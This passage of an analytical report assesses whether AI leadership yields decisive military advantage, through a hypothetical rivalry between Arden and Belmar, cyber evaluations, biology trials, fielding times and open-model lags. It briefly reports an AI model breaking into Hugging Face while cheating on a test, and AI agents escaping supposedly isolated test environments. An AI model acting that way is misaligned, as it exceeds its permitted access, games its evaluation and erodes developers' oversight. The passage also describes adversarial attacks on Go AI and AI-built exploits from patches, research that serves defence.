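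Even so, the results remove an important limit on cyber warfare. Sulmeyer (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack*, argues that a shortage of experts is the main reason hacking has not had strategic effects, and that AI will ease this shortage. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, says that planners have to prepare and synchronise cyber operations well in advance, and that sufficiently capable AI could remove that delay.

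### Writing software and growing cells

AI has improved at software tasks about as fast as at hacking. AISI estimates how long a task, measured by the time a human expert would need, the best models can complete 80% of the time. In February 2026, it found that this length had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024 for cyber tasks, and later models exceeded that trend. For software tasks, AISI calculates a doubling time of 4.2 months from the results of METR, a non-profit research group. Both estimates have wide margins of error, and AISI's estimates for longer cyber tasks depend on only six tasks of eight hours or more.

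The similar pace supports the second premise only modestly, because hacking largely consists of understanding and writing code. Evidence that two skills with little in common had improved together would be stronger. A software score also doesn't measure AI research as a whole, which also requires choosing good questions and running large experiments on scarce chips.

Laboratory biology is a better contrast because someone has to handle the cells physically. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* drew on tests of more than 30 systems. According to the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, models now outperform PhD-level researchers on tests of scientific knowledge and help non-experts succeed at laboratory work they couldn't do before.

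*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial that tested the second claim. Its 153 participants had little laboratory experience. Of these, 77 were randomly assigned to use the leading models of mid-2025 without the usual safety filters, while the other 76 had only the ordinary internet. Over eight weeks the participants worked alone on five tasks that together model the creation of a virus from its genetic sequence.

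Only four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) completed the three core tasks. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the others, a difference that chance could plausibly explain. The AI group also got further through 21 of the 22 intermediate steps. Across all the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62 times. The models' suggestions for genetic sequences and materials were often wrong. Both groups said YouTube had helped them most.

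So few people finished that the trial could have missed a moderate benefit. It also tested beginners, whereas a state weapons programme would employ trained biologists, who might get more out of a model or might already know most of the information in its answers. Still, it is the largest public trial of its kind, and it shows that a high score on a knowledge test can be a poor guide to success in the lab.

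Comparing this result directly with Zero Energy would be unfair, because the biology trial used models more than a year older. In 2025 the best models completed only about half of AISI's apprentice-level cyber tasks. Part of the apparent gap between hacking and biology therefore comes from comparing different generations of AI. Nobody has published a similar laboratory trial with 2026 models.

The headline findings the department lists do not include intelligence analysis, weapons design or logistics. Armed forces probably test AI for these jobs themselves and keep many of the results secret. For some of these jobs, the closest substitute for test results is *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare* (Burdette et al., 2026), a RAND study that relies on theory and models of combat.

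| Domain | Best measurement or substitute | Result | Physical step that follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber operations | AISI's Zero Energy range, December 2026, with no human defenders | GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in 12 of 12 runs | Often none; isolated systems may need someone to carry in a device |
| Software and AI research | METR's software tasks, as AISI read them in 2026; they don't cover all of AI research | Length of task completed 80% of the time doubles every 4.2 months | None for most software; chips and electricity for AI research |
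| Laboratory biology | Hong and colleagues' randomised trial of 153 novices, summer 2025 | 5.2% finished with AI and 6.6% without | Weeks of skilled work by hand |
| Intelligence analysis | No test score; the RAND team's assessment from theory | AI combines reports faster, but deception can keep pace | Sensors have to collect the data, and forces have to act on it |
| Weapons design | No test score; the RAND team's cost estimates | A robotic fighter could cost 4.7 times less than a crewed one | Prototypes, trials, factories and training |
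| Logistics | No test score; not one of the RAND team's four competitions | Unknown | Moving fuel, ammunition and spare parts |

### Contests in which AI helps the defender

A military advantage depends on what AI does for both sides, so Burdette and his colleagues divide war into four contests: quantity against quality, hiding against finding, centralised against decentralised command, and cyber attack against cyber defence.

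On the first, they conclude that cheap uncrewed machines will become more competitive with small numbers of excellent ones. ScienceBlog's *The Next War Will Be Won by Whoever Has the Most Expendable* describes their example, in which 300 excellent robotic fighters meet 950 cheap drones. It uses Lanchester's square law, a model from the First World War in which a force's strength is the lethality of each unit multiplied by the square of the number of units. If each fighter is nine times as lethal as a drone, the fighters' strength is 9 × 300², or 810,000, and the drones' is 950², or 902,500, so the drones win with about 300 left.

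A force therefore needs only three times as many aircraft to overcome a ninefold advantage in lethality. The larger force used to cost more in total than the smaller, better one. But the RAND team estimates that a crewed Chinese J-20 would cost 4.7 times as much as a robotic fighter like the experimental XQ-58, so three of the robotic fighters would cost about 64% as much as one J-20. If Belmar has good factories and adequate autopilots, it might be able to counter Arden's best aircraft without having an AI as good as the one that designed them.

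However, the square law assumes that every aircraft on one side can shoot at every aircraft on the other. If Arden's AI planned the battle so well that the drones arrived 100 at a time, then by the same formula Arden would destroy all 950 and lose about 18 fighters. Better planning can undo an advantage in numbers, at least for an attacker that can choose when and where to fight.

AI helps both the side that is hiding and the side that is searching. It can combine satellite images, radio intercepts and radar much faster than analysts can. Edward Geist co-wrote the report, and its argument that no machine is sure to solve every such problem in time largely repeats one he had already made about decoys. He and his colleagues add that successful deception has often depended on a few talented amateurs, whereas AI could organise it continuously, timing movements for gaps in satellite coverage and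 occasionally revealing a real unit to add to the confusion.

An army can be run mainly from headquarters or by local units, and AI changes the balance between the two less than one might expect. Today, senior officers can set goals and let local units decide how to achieve them. The RAND team thinks this will remain the best arrangement because headquarters and units at the front each know things the other doesn't. An AI watching Belmar's whole army would depend on sensors and radio links, some of which Belmar could jam.

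In cyber conflict, the team expects defenders to gain in the long term. Defenders have to protect everything because an attacker needs only one flaw, but AI could help programmers remove flaws before anyone uses the software. The benefit might take a long time to appear. In an invented example, Arden has a 5% chance of finding each exploitable flaw in a program within a year. If the program has 200 flaws, Arden is practically certain to find at least one. If AI removes 90% of them, Arden still has a 64% chance of finding one of the remaining 20. The chance falls to about 10% only when AI has removed 99% of the flaws.

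Homeland Security News Wire's *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare* adds the team's caveat that attackers will always have some ability to get in. Anyone who took over an AI system guarding a network could also control much of that network. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, declines to say whether attackers or defenders will win, because their goals are too varied for a single answer.

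Defenders have already had some success with AI. AISI staff spent two weeks using leading models to search a test copy of their own research platform for faulty settings, and fixed several real problems. Irregular Warfare Initiative's *AI in Cyber Conflict*, which expects AI to help attackers first and defenders later, credits the company Hugging Face with using its own AI agents to detect a break-in almost instantly, though only after its network had been breached. The intruder was an OpenAI model trying to cheat on a test. Alias Robotics' *The Unfair Advantage in Cyber Defense* claims that an automated defender cut attackers' success to between 0% and 55%, but the company sells such tools, and the range is too wide to be very informative.

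The RAND team advises the United States not to plan for "an unassailable AI first-mover advantage" and to expect skilled opponents who adapt. That advice is reasonable for a contest between two advanced states, but it is less reassuring for Belmar, because several of the defensive gains come from using AI.

### From a design to equipment in service

In the domains that need new equipment, a better design is only the first step. James Fearon notes in the volume by Kreps and colleagues that even after factories have produced a new drone swarm, a military has to make thousands more decisions before it can use the drones in operations. The people making these decisions have different goals and know things that others don't.

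He adds that some of these difficulties have no perfect solution, however intelligent the planner is. Suppose the army prefers design A to B and B to C, the navy prefers B to C and C to A, and the air force prefers C to A and A to B. Two of the three services then prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A, so every design loses to another in a majority vote. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no voting rule can meet a few modest conditions of fairness and avoid every problem of this kind. Another theorem shows that people can gain by misstating their preferences under practically any rule that takes account of more than one person's wishes.

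A defence minister can break the deadlock by choosing design A, and armed forces are better at giving orders than most organisations. Arrow's theorem is therefore a weak limit on Arden. A bigger problem is that the minister still depends on information from officers, who may exaggerate what they need or hide what has gone wrong.

The record of adoption is mixed. The US Defense Department set up Project Maven in April 2017 to find objects in drone video with AI, and analysts were using early versions in the Middle East by the end of that year. But Maven became a permanent programme with its own budget line only in 2023. In August 2023 the department promised to field thousands of cheap autonomous machines within two years under a plan called Replicator, but it had reportedly received only hundreds by the deadline. The US Army now wants to produce at least a million drones by 2028, though the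 industry is not yet close to that scale.

These delays are far shorter than the decades armies took to absorb electricity. They also come from peacetime or from wars that did not threaten the United States itself, and a frightened government would move faster. But CSET doubts that AI alone will transform war, because earlier military revolutions also required new equipment, new ways of fighting and new organisations.

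Suppose Arden takes 24 months to field a new capability, six to design it and 18 to test, produce and staff it. If AI makes design ten times faster, design takes 0.6 months but the other stages still take 18, so the cycle shrinks only to 18.6 months. Belmar, which needs six months to respond, is then exposed 32% of the time, up from 25%. In the original speed calculation, where everything became ten times faster, Belmar was always exposed.

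| What becomes faster | Arden's cycle | Share of the time Belmar is exposed |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 24 months | 25% |
| Design, ten times | 18.6 months | 32% |
| Design, ten times; all other stages, twice | 9.6 months | 63% |
| Design, ten times; all other stages, three times | 6.6 months | 91% |
| Every stage, ten times | 2.4 months | 100% |

Even if design were instant, Belmar would be exposed only a third of the time. But if design takes 0.6 months, the other stages need to become only a little over three times faster, rather than ten, to keep Belmar exposed permanently.

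The calculation also favors Belmar because it assumes that Arden works on one project at a time. If AI makes designers plentiful, Arden could start a new project every three months. Each would still take 18.6 months to reach the troops, but after the first arrived, another would follow every three months, and Belmar would never catch up. To keep that pace, Arden would need enough factories, test ranges and trained crews for about six projects at once, so its production capacity would matter more than the length of any single cycle.

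### Software, robots and forces already in service

Supporters of the argument have three ways around the limit that fielding imposes, and the easiest is to change only the software. *Offset X Evolved* (2025), from the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), an American think tank, predicts that a force that can improve its capabilities and tactics overnight will crush one "stuck in a multi-year procurement cycle".

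Many Ukrainian drones can now fly the last several hundred metres to a target by themselves if a jammer breaks their radio link. Once a drone has a suitable camera and processor, its makers can improve that guidance with a software update. A countermeasure that took Belmar six months to build might then work for only days. Some checks on each update still take time, because a faulty one could ground every drone at once or make them attack the wrong target.

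Robots could speed up production too. They would not need to be superhuman, because the table shows how much doubling the speed of the work outside design would achieve. But someone would first have to build the robots and obtain explosives, chips and metal for them to work on. Automation would help sooner with staffing. The RAND team points out that robotic aircraft need no pilot training, and that a military could store them for years like missiles, testing them occasionally. Arden could skip much of the crew preparation, though it would still need mechanics and people to plan missions.

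The remaining way is to make better use of what Arden already owns. Suppose it has 1,000 missiles and 30% of them hit something useful. If better analysis of existing satellite images raises that to 60%, the number of useful hits doubles from 300 to 600 with no new missiles. This is the most troubling reply for Belmar, because it could come quickly and with little warning. But once nearly every missile hits something useful, Arden needs more missiles to improve further, and it will use up the ones it has twice as fast if the AI also finds twice as many targets.

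All three replies work best for software and the equipment it controls, and much less well for a sensor that nobody has built or a submarine that takes years to complete.

### What Belmar would have to defend first

Belmar's ordinary computer networks would be in danger first, because AI's measured gains are largest in cyber skills and a cyber attack requires no manufacturing. The most vulnerable would be those of railways, fuel companies, hospitals and arms suppliers, which often run old software and have nobody monitoring them at night. Haigh thinks it possible, and perhaps likely, that the newest models could compromise some British companies' networks without human help. Belmar would also soon face threats besides Arden, since freely downloadable models trail the leading ones by four to seven months in cyber skills, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber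 performance from just four months ago*.

Belmar's isolated command systems and well-monitored military networks should hold out longer. Forces that rely on Arden's analysts being slow would be in danger next, such as a missile unit that counts on moving before anyone studies yesterday's satellite pictures. AI would affect drones and jammers at about the same time, since both sides can alter them largely through software. This part of the order is less certain because it rests on reasoning about how AI would reach the battlefield, without tests like those run on cyber ranges.

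New missiles, interceptors and undersea sensors would probably come later, after trials and construction that Belmar has some chance of observing. The timing of biological weapons is harder to predict. The 2025 trial suggests that a lack of laboratory skill slows beginners, but a state with experienced biologists would already have that skill.

Belmar would therefore probably not face new capabilities in all six domains at once, and could spend on its networks first. But an early attack on those networks could weaken its defences elsewhere. If hackers damaged its factories' computers and lengthened its response time from six months to nine, Belmar would be exposed to new weapons 48% of the time instead of 32%, even if Arden still fielded them only every 18.6 months.

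## Whether a state with weaker AI can defend itself

Belmar would probably have to defend its computer networks first. Banks and governments faced a milder version of this problem in 2026, when AI companies gave only selected users access to models that were unusually good at hacking. Older evidence from board games also indicates how far a weaker player can get against a stronger one. How much either applies to Belmar depends on whether it has no advanced AI, AI some months behind Arden's, or AI comparable to Arden's.

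### Defenders with the best models

In April 2026 Anthropic gave about 50 organisations access to Mythos Preview, the first model to complete one of AISI's simulated attacks. Anthropic kept the model from the public because it thought no company had safeguards strong enough to prevent misuse. A month later, Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported that the company and these partners had found more than 10,000 serious vulnerabilities (software flaws that an attacker could use). Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with an older Anthropic model.

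Repairs were much slower in open-source software, which volunteers often maintain. By late May Anthropic had told maintainers about 530 serious flaws, and they had patched 75. A patch took two weeks on average, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to report flaws more slowly. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, Schneier (2026) called the data "fishy", complained that Anthropic wouldn't release details, and denied that Mythos Preview was better than other models at finding flaws. AISI's tests did show that it was better at a different skill, carrying out a whole attack.

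By November the gap between flaws found and flaws fixed had grown. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) reports that Anthropic listed 37,966 findings but had marked only 217 as fixed, 15 of them since September. VulnCheck sells information about vulnerabilities, so it has an interest in the subject. Its count leaves out repairs that Anthropic's partners made to their own products, and Anthropic has said that maintainers sometimes fix a flaw without announcing it.

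People have to check each finding, and there are too few people to do it. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, Anthropic had manually reviewed only about 6,000 of some 29,000 candidate flaws by October. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the data-transfer program curl, analysed 34 of Anthropic's reports and concluded that 19 did not describe a vulnerability.

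Companies with their own engineers have done better. Microsoft issued more than 5,100 security fixes between January and mid-November 2026, compared with about 100 a month in 2025, according to Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026). Anthropic says that customers used Claude Opus 4.7, a model on general sale, to patch over 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks, mostly in their own code. These results are encouraging for Belmar because they suggest that engineers who know their own software can repair a lot of it without the best AI.

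### Defenders without them

Some American banks received Mythos Preview in April, while the rest of the industry tried to catch up (Reuters, *Banking industry scrambles for Anthropic's Mythos as global regulators review risks*, 2026). Michael Theurer, the chief supervisor at Germany's central bank, said that German banks understood the threat but could not "test which vulnerabilities it is capable of identifying". He wanted European governments to ask the United States to share the technology (Canepa, *EU should seek access to Anthropic's Mythos, Bundesbank says*, 2026).

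Regulators had the same difficulty. ActuIA's *AI & Banks* says that the European Central Bank could order banks to repair their systems but could not supply the tool that found the flaws. India's national payments body also sought early access to the model. Retail Banker International notes that Anthropic ran the model on tightly controlled servers in the United States, which made it harder to test with Indian data.

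These banks could not measure the danger or find the flaws before an attacker did. But they had other AI models and their own security staff, so they were better off than a state with no advanced AI. The officials also did not say that anyone had used Mythos Preview to attack a bank. The officials' complaints are good evidence of dependence on a foreign company, but they do not show how much damage a lack of access would cause.

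Access can also end suddenly. On 2 June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced that about 150 more organisations, in over 15 countries, would receive Mythos Preview. Ten days later, the US government ordered the company to bar all foreign nationals from two newer models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the company had to shut off both models for every customer to comply. An American official confirmed the order to Bloomberg.

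By October Anthropic was offering its most capable models to security professionals who qualified for one of three levels of access. OpenAI similarly limited GPT-6 Astra's advanced hacking abilities to a group of testers at first, with wider access for defenders to follow (*Path to Astra*, 2026). In November it released a version trained for security research to a small group of approved customers (Riley, *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber, an Astra model built to keep vulnerability research*, 2026). Belmar might get such access in peacetime, but Arden's government could withdraw it within hours of a crisis.

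### Whether the repairs protect everyone

A state with no advanced AI can benefit from repairs that others make to shared software. A patch that Mozilla makes with the best model protects every Firefox user who installs it, including users in Belmar. Early work with OpenAI's security model turned up 81 more serious flaws in Firefox, and Riley says Mozilla has fixed many of them.

But a patch also reveals the flaw it repairs, because anyone can compare the old code with the new. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* summarises an experiment with GLM 5.3, a Chinese model that anyone can download. The researchers gave it Firefox fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet delivered to users. It turned them into working attacks on six releases, at about $1,000 each, and the victim only had to click once. InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026) reports that Anil Madhavapeddy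 wants open-source projects to patch and release faster because AI agents can build attacks from public clues. So a repair made with the best AI can leave users who are slow to install it in more danger than before.

Many organisations are slow to fix software flaws. Anthropic reported a flaw in Linux, the operating system on most servers, that could let an attacker take over some machines remotely without logging in. The developers fixed it in mid-October, but two of the main versions, Ubuntu and Red Hat, were still vulnerable on 31 October, according to Hackaday. Business Standard's *AI makes finding open source flaws easier* cites one study in which serious flaws took an average of 55 days to fix, and another in which half of the flaws in code borrowed from other developers remained after 358 days. If organisations fixed the same share of the remaining flaws in borrowed code each day,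 94% would still be there after a month.

Belmar also has software that nobody else uses, such as the programs in its missile launchers, and no foreign company will patch it. Arden may also keep a flaw secret. The US National Security Agency used one in Microsoft Windows for years before telling the company. Microsoft released a fix in March 2017, but two months later the WannaCry attack used the same flaw to disable computers that didn't have the fix, including many in British hospitals.

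Belmar's engineers could begin by fixing the flaws that attackers are known to use. Hackaday reported that of roughly 95,000 flaws catalogued in 2026 by mid-November, only about 200 were on the US government's list of those under attack. Fixing those first is a sensible defence against criminals, but it works less well against a state like Arden, which could hold undisclosed flaws in reserve for a war.

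Belmar can fall back on isolating the systems that it can't patch in time. In several incidents during 2026, AI agents reached outside systems from tests that their developers had believed were isolated. Such a test may be physically connected to other networks and rely on software rules to block the connection, so one wrong setting can let an agent out. A true air gap has no physical connection, so the incidents are better evidence about faulty settings than about air gaps. Belmar would still need to check that its "isolated" systems don't rely on software rules.

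### Defending with older or equal AI

The best real example of defence with somewhat weaker AI is Hugging Face, which OpenAI's agents broke into in July. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2, a free Chinese model some months behind the best, to help defend itself. The company's chief executive, Clem Delangue, says that a system that stops one attack can stop millions more. A critic in the same article replies that attackers adapt faster than defenders, since a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, which is too fast for a hospital to match.

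Hugging Face's experience shows that an older model can be useful against a stronger attacker. But an enemy state might have tried harder to hide than OpenAI's agents did, or done more damage before anyone noticed.

If Belmar's AI were comparable to Arden's, it would often find the same flaws. The developers of OpenSSH, a program for logging in to computers remotely, say they have seen several cases in which another researcher independently found a bug that AI tools had already identified. Belmar might then find and repair a flaw that Arden had been saving for a war.

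Even so, a state with equal AI would not fix every flaw in its software. Suppose Arden's AI finds 20 flaws in Belmar's railway software, and Belmar's AI independently has an 80% chance of finding each one. Belmar would find 16 on average, but it would have a 99% chance of missing at least one. It would also have to repair the flaws it found. In October an automated OpenAI system produced 948 working ways for an ordinary user to take full control of a Linux computer, at about $1,279 each. During the ten days of the search, other contributors patched just over 100 flaws of that type, Hackaday reports. Belmar would still need to detect intruders and limit what they could do, and AI as good as Arden's would help.

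### A blind spot in Go

The board game Go offers a clearer case of a weaker player beating a much stronger one. In work published in 2022 and 2023, Tony Wang and colleagues trained a program to beat KataGo, a Go program that is stronger than any human. Human amateurs could beat their program, but it won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings.

The attacking program led KataGo to build a large ring of stones around a small enemy group, then surrounded the ring. KataGo rated the ring as safe until it could no longer be saved. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur on the research team, learned the method and won 14 of 15 games against KataGo without a computer's help.

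KataGo's developers tried to repair the weakness by adding examples of the trap to its training. In 2024 Tom Tseng and colleagues, including Wang, tested three repairs: training on hand-made examples, repeated training against new attackers, and a different type of neural network. Some repairs stopped the original attack, but newly trained attackers beat all three versions, winning 91%, 81% and 78% of their games. Most of the new attacks were variations on the same ring. The researchers knew what the weakness was but could not fully remove it, even in a game with simple, fixed rules.

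So an AI that is far better than people on average can still have a weakness that a much weaker opponent can exploit. Arden's targeting system might have one, perhaps an arrangement of vehicles it always misjudges. But Wang's team could consult KataGo's neural network as often as they liked while training their attacker, and losing a practice game had no consequences. Belmar could not practise this way against a secret military system.

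The weaker state might practise on an open model and hope that Arden's has the same weakness. Some weaknesses carry over, since Wang's program won a small share of games against two other Go programs it had never practised on. But the state would need some AI of its own, because researchers needed machine learning to find the trick, even though Pelrine could then use it without a computer.

### Chess engines that start with fewer pieces

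Chess is evidence in Arden's favour, because strong chess programs can beat expert humans even when they start with less material. In 2007 the program Rybka beat the grandmaster Jaan Ehlvest by 5½ to 2½ after giving up a pawn in each game. In 2016 Komodo played four handicap games against Hikaru Nakamura, one of the best players in the world. It drew the first three, in which it gave up either a pawn, or a rook in exchange for a knight, and won the fourth, in which Nakamura had several free moves at the start.

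In 2020, the grandmaster David Smerdon beat the chess program Komodo 5–1 when it started each game without a knight. Since then, versions of another program, Leela Chess Zero, trained for handicap games, have beaten grandmasters in fast games despite starting without a knight. Better programs have thus made up for larger handicaps, although the human still wins if the handicap is large enough.

These results make it seem less likely that Belmar could offset Arden's better planning just by having more tanks, but they also suggest that planning can't overcome every shortage. If Arden is also richer, as a leader in AI probably would be, it may have both better plans and more equipment.

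War differs from chess and Go in ways that mostly help the defender. Players of these games see the whole board, know the rules and can put each piece exactly where they want it. A general has to guess where many of the enemy's forces are, and his own units may get lost or run out of fuel. A nuclear-armed state that is losing can also do the winner more harm than the victory is worth, which a losing chess player can't. But unlike a chess engine, an attacker in war can study the defender for years, strike without warning and invent new weapons.

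### How many months behind

The difference between a state with no advanced AI of its own and one that is months behind may be smaller than it sounds, because anyone with suitable computers can download an open-weight model (one whose developer has published its weights). In May 2026 Epoch AI, a research organisation, estimated that the best open-weight models had lagged the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. On the index Epoch used, which combines many tests, the average gap was 8 points, about the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

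In July, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compared two open models with earlier closed ones. On 70 short hacking tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best models released four months before it. On The Last Ones, a simulated company network, it got about as far as a model released nearly seven months before it. AISI treats this second result as weaker evidence because it has fewer tests of that kind. Through most of 2025, AISI had measured a lag of six to ten months.

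The gap may not have kept narrowing. In October Epoch AI found the leading open model six to seven months behind on hacking, though it used a different method. AISI warned that its result didn't predict whether open models would match the large jumps that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made in April. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open model for hacking when it appeared, but still significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models.

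Some of the disagreement comes from the choice of tests. Interconnects, a newsletter about AI, explains that CAISI's wider estimates of the gap depend heavily on which tests it includes, while the gap on Epoch's index has stayed between three and seven months since early 2025. Both organisations test models in a simple standard set-up, so neither measures exactly how well a large, skilled team of hackers could use them.

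None of these figures covers intelligence analysis or weapons design. They also describe models that Belmar could download for free, so a state that trained good models of its own might be less far behind. A state that relies on downloads depends on foreign companies continuing to publish their models.

### Copying and theft

One way to catch up is distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a better one. Suppose Belmar's engineers give Arden's model a million programming problems and record its solutions. They then train their own model to produce similar solutions, without seeing Arden's code or weights. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of doing this through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models.

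Distillation works only if the copier can query the better model, and it may copy some skills better than others. British and American government testers found that Kimi K3, a Chinese open model, was well behind the leading American models at attacking software, although it beat GLM-5.2. The Decoder suggests that distillation may explain the gap. A plausible reason is that the American companies try to block dangerous hacking requests, so a copier would get few good answers to copy.

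Belmar could steal the whole model by copying its weights. It would then have everything the model could do on the day of the theft, but not the next version. Belmar might instead steal technical knowledge. In January 2026 an American jury found the former Google engineer Linwei Ding guilty of stealing thousands of pages of confidential documents about the company's AI chips and data centres.

Soviet spies obtained detailed plans of the American plutonium bomb in 1945, but the Soviet Union didn't test its copy until August 1949 because it first had to build reactors and produce the plutonium. If Belmar already has enough chips to run a stolen AI model, it needs no such construction, which makes theft more useful for AI than it was for the bomb.

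### A lag of months and the time to field forces

A lag of a few months may matter little for weapons that take years to reach the troops. If Arden's AI designs a missile today that enters service in 18 months, Belmar could have similar AI for about a year before facing it. Belmar could use that AI to work out what Arden was likely to build, since similar models may produce similar designs.

This table uses the fielding times from the earlier invented example. It assumes that Arden starts designing a weapon on the day its new AI is ready, that Belmar gets similar AI four or seven months later, and that Belmar then needs six months to field a counter:

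| Arden's time from design to service | Similar AI, 4-month lag | Similar AI, 7-month lag | Counter in service, 4-month lag | Counter in service, 7-month lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18.6 months | 14.6 months before the weapon | 11.6 months before | 8.6 months before | 5.6 months before |
| 9.6 months | 5.6 months before | 2.6 months before | 0.4 months after | 3.4 months after |
| 6.6 months | 2.6 months before | 0.4 months after | 3.4 months after | 6.4 months after |
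| 2.4 months | 1.6 months after | 4.6 months after | 7.6 months after | 10.6 months after |

Belmar can get similar AI in time more easily than it can build a counter in time. If Arden takes 9.6 months to build the weapon, Belmar gets similar AI before the weapon arrives with either lag, but its counter is late with both. The counter is ready in time with both lags only if Arden takes more than 13 months. To have it ready earlier, Belmar would have to start building sooner, perhaps by using its older AI or by watching Arden's tests.

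Real armed forces have usually taken longer than that to adopt new equipment in quantity, even when it was fairly simple, so a lag of four to seven months looks manageable for ships, missiles and undersea sensors. The comparison does not apply to hacking, because Arden could use a new model against Belmar's networks the day training finished, months before Belmar had anything similar.

### Why a short lag could still be too long

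People who expect a general AI to be decisive can reply that a short lag matters more when progress is faster. At ten times the present pace, a four-month lag would equal 40 months of progress at today's rate. Forty months before Epoch's May 2026 estimate was January 2023, before OpenAI released GPT-4. A state with a model from early 2023 would be in serious trouble against one with a model from 2026.

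The reply assumes that the follower's delay stays the same while everything else speeds up. If Belmar's delay comes from training and testing its own models, AI might speed up that work too, perhaps cutting the delay to weeks. If Belmar is waiting for a foreign company to publish a model or for a spy to steal one, AI will not necessarily shorten the wait. Belmar therefore has more reason to worry if it depends on other people's models.

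Public estimates of the lag may also be too low, because they mostly compare models that developers have released or let outsiders test. Suppose Arden uses its best model in secret for eight months before releasing it, and open models match it four months after the release. The real lag is then a year, and with the 18.6-month fielding time, Belmar's counter would arrive only about 18 days before the weapon. Secrecy would also prevent distillation, since Belmar can't query a model it can't access.

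The restrictions of 2026 show that companies and governments are willing to hold models back. They also suggest that it would be hard to keep a lead through secrecy alone. In June, Anthropic expected many other AI companies to have models like Mythos Preview within six to 12 months. Hiding a model does not stop rivals who can make the same discoveries themselves, though it would slow a state that could only copy.

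Computing power is a more lasting advantage. Suppose Belmar steals Arden's best model but has only a twentieth of Arden's chips for running it. Arden can run 20 copies for every one of Belmar's. If progress depends on research effort raised to the power 0.75, as in MacAskill and Moorhouse's model, Arden's research would at first go about 9.5 times as fast as Belmar's.

Renting more computers might not solve this. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) roughly estimates that the world's capacity to run AI models is growing three- to fourfold a year, while demand is growing about tenfold. If both trends continued for a year, demand would grow 2.5 to 3.3 times relative to supply. Arden and its companies could outbid Belmar for the remaining chips, or Arden could forbid their sale.

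Defending a network takes much less computing than running a large research programme. AISI estimated that one long attempt at a simulated network attack with GLM-5.2 cost about $46, so Belmar could test 10,000 of its own networks this way, once each, for about $460,000. A shortage of chips would hold back Belmar's weapons research long before it prevented the state from looking for its own weak points.
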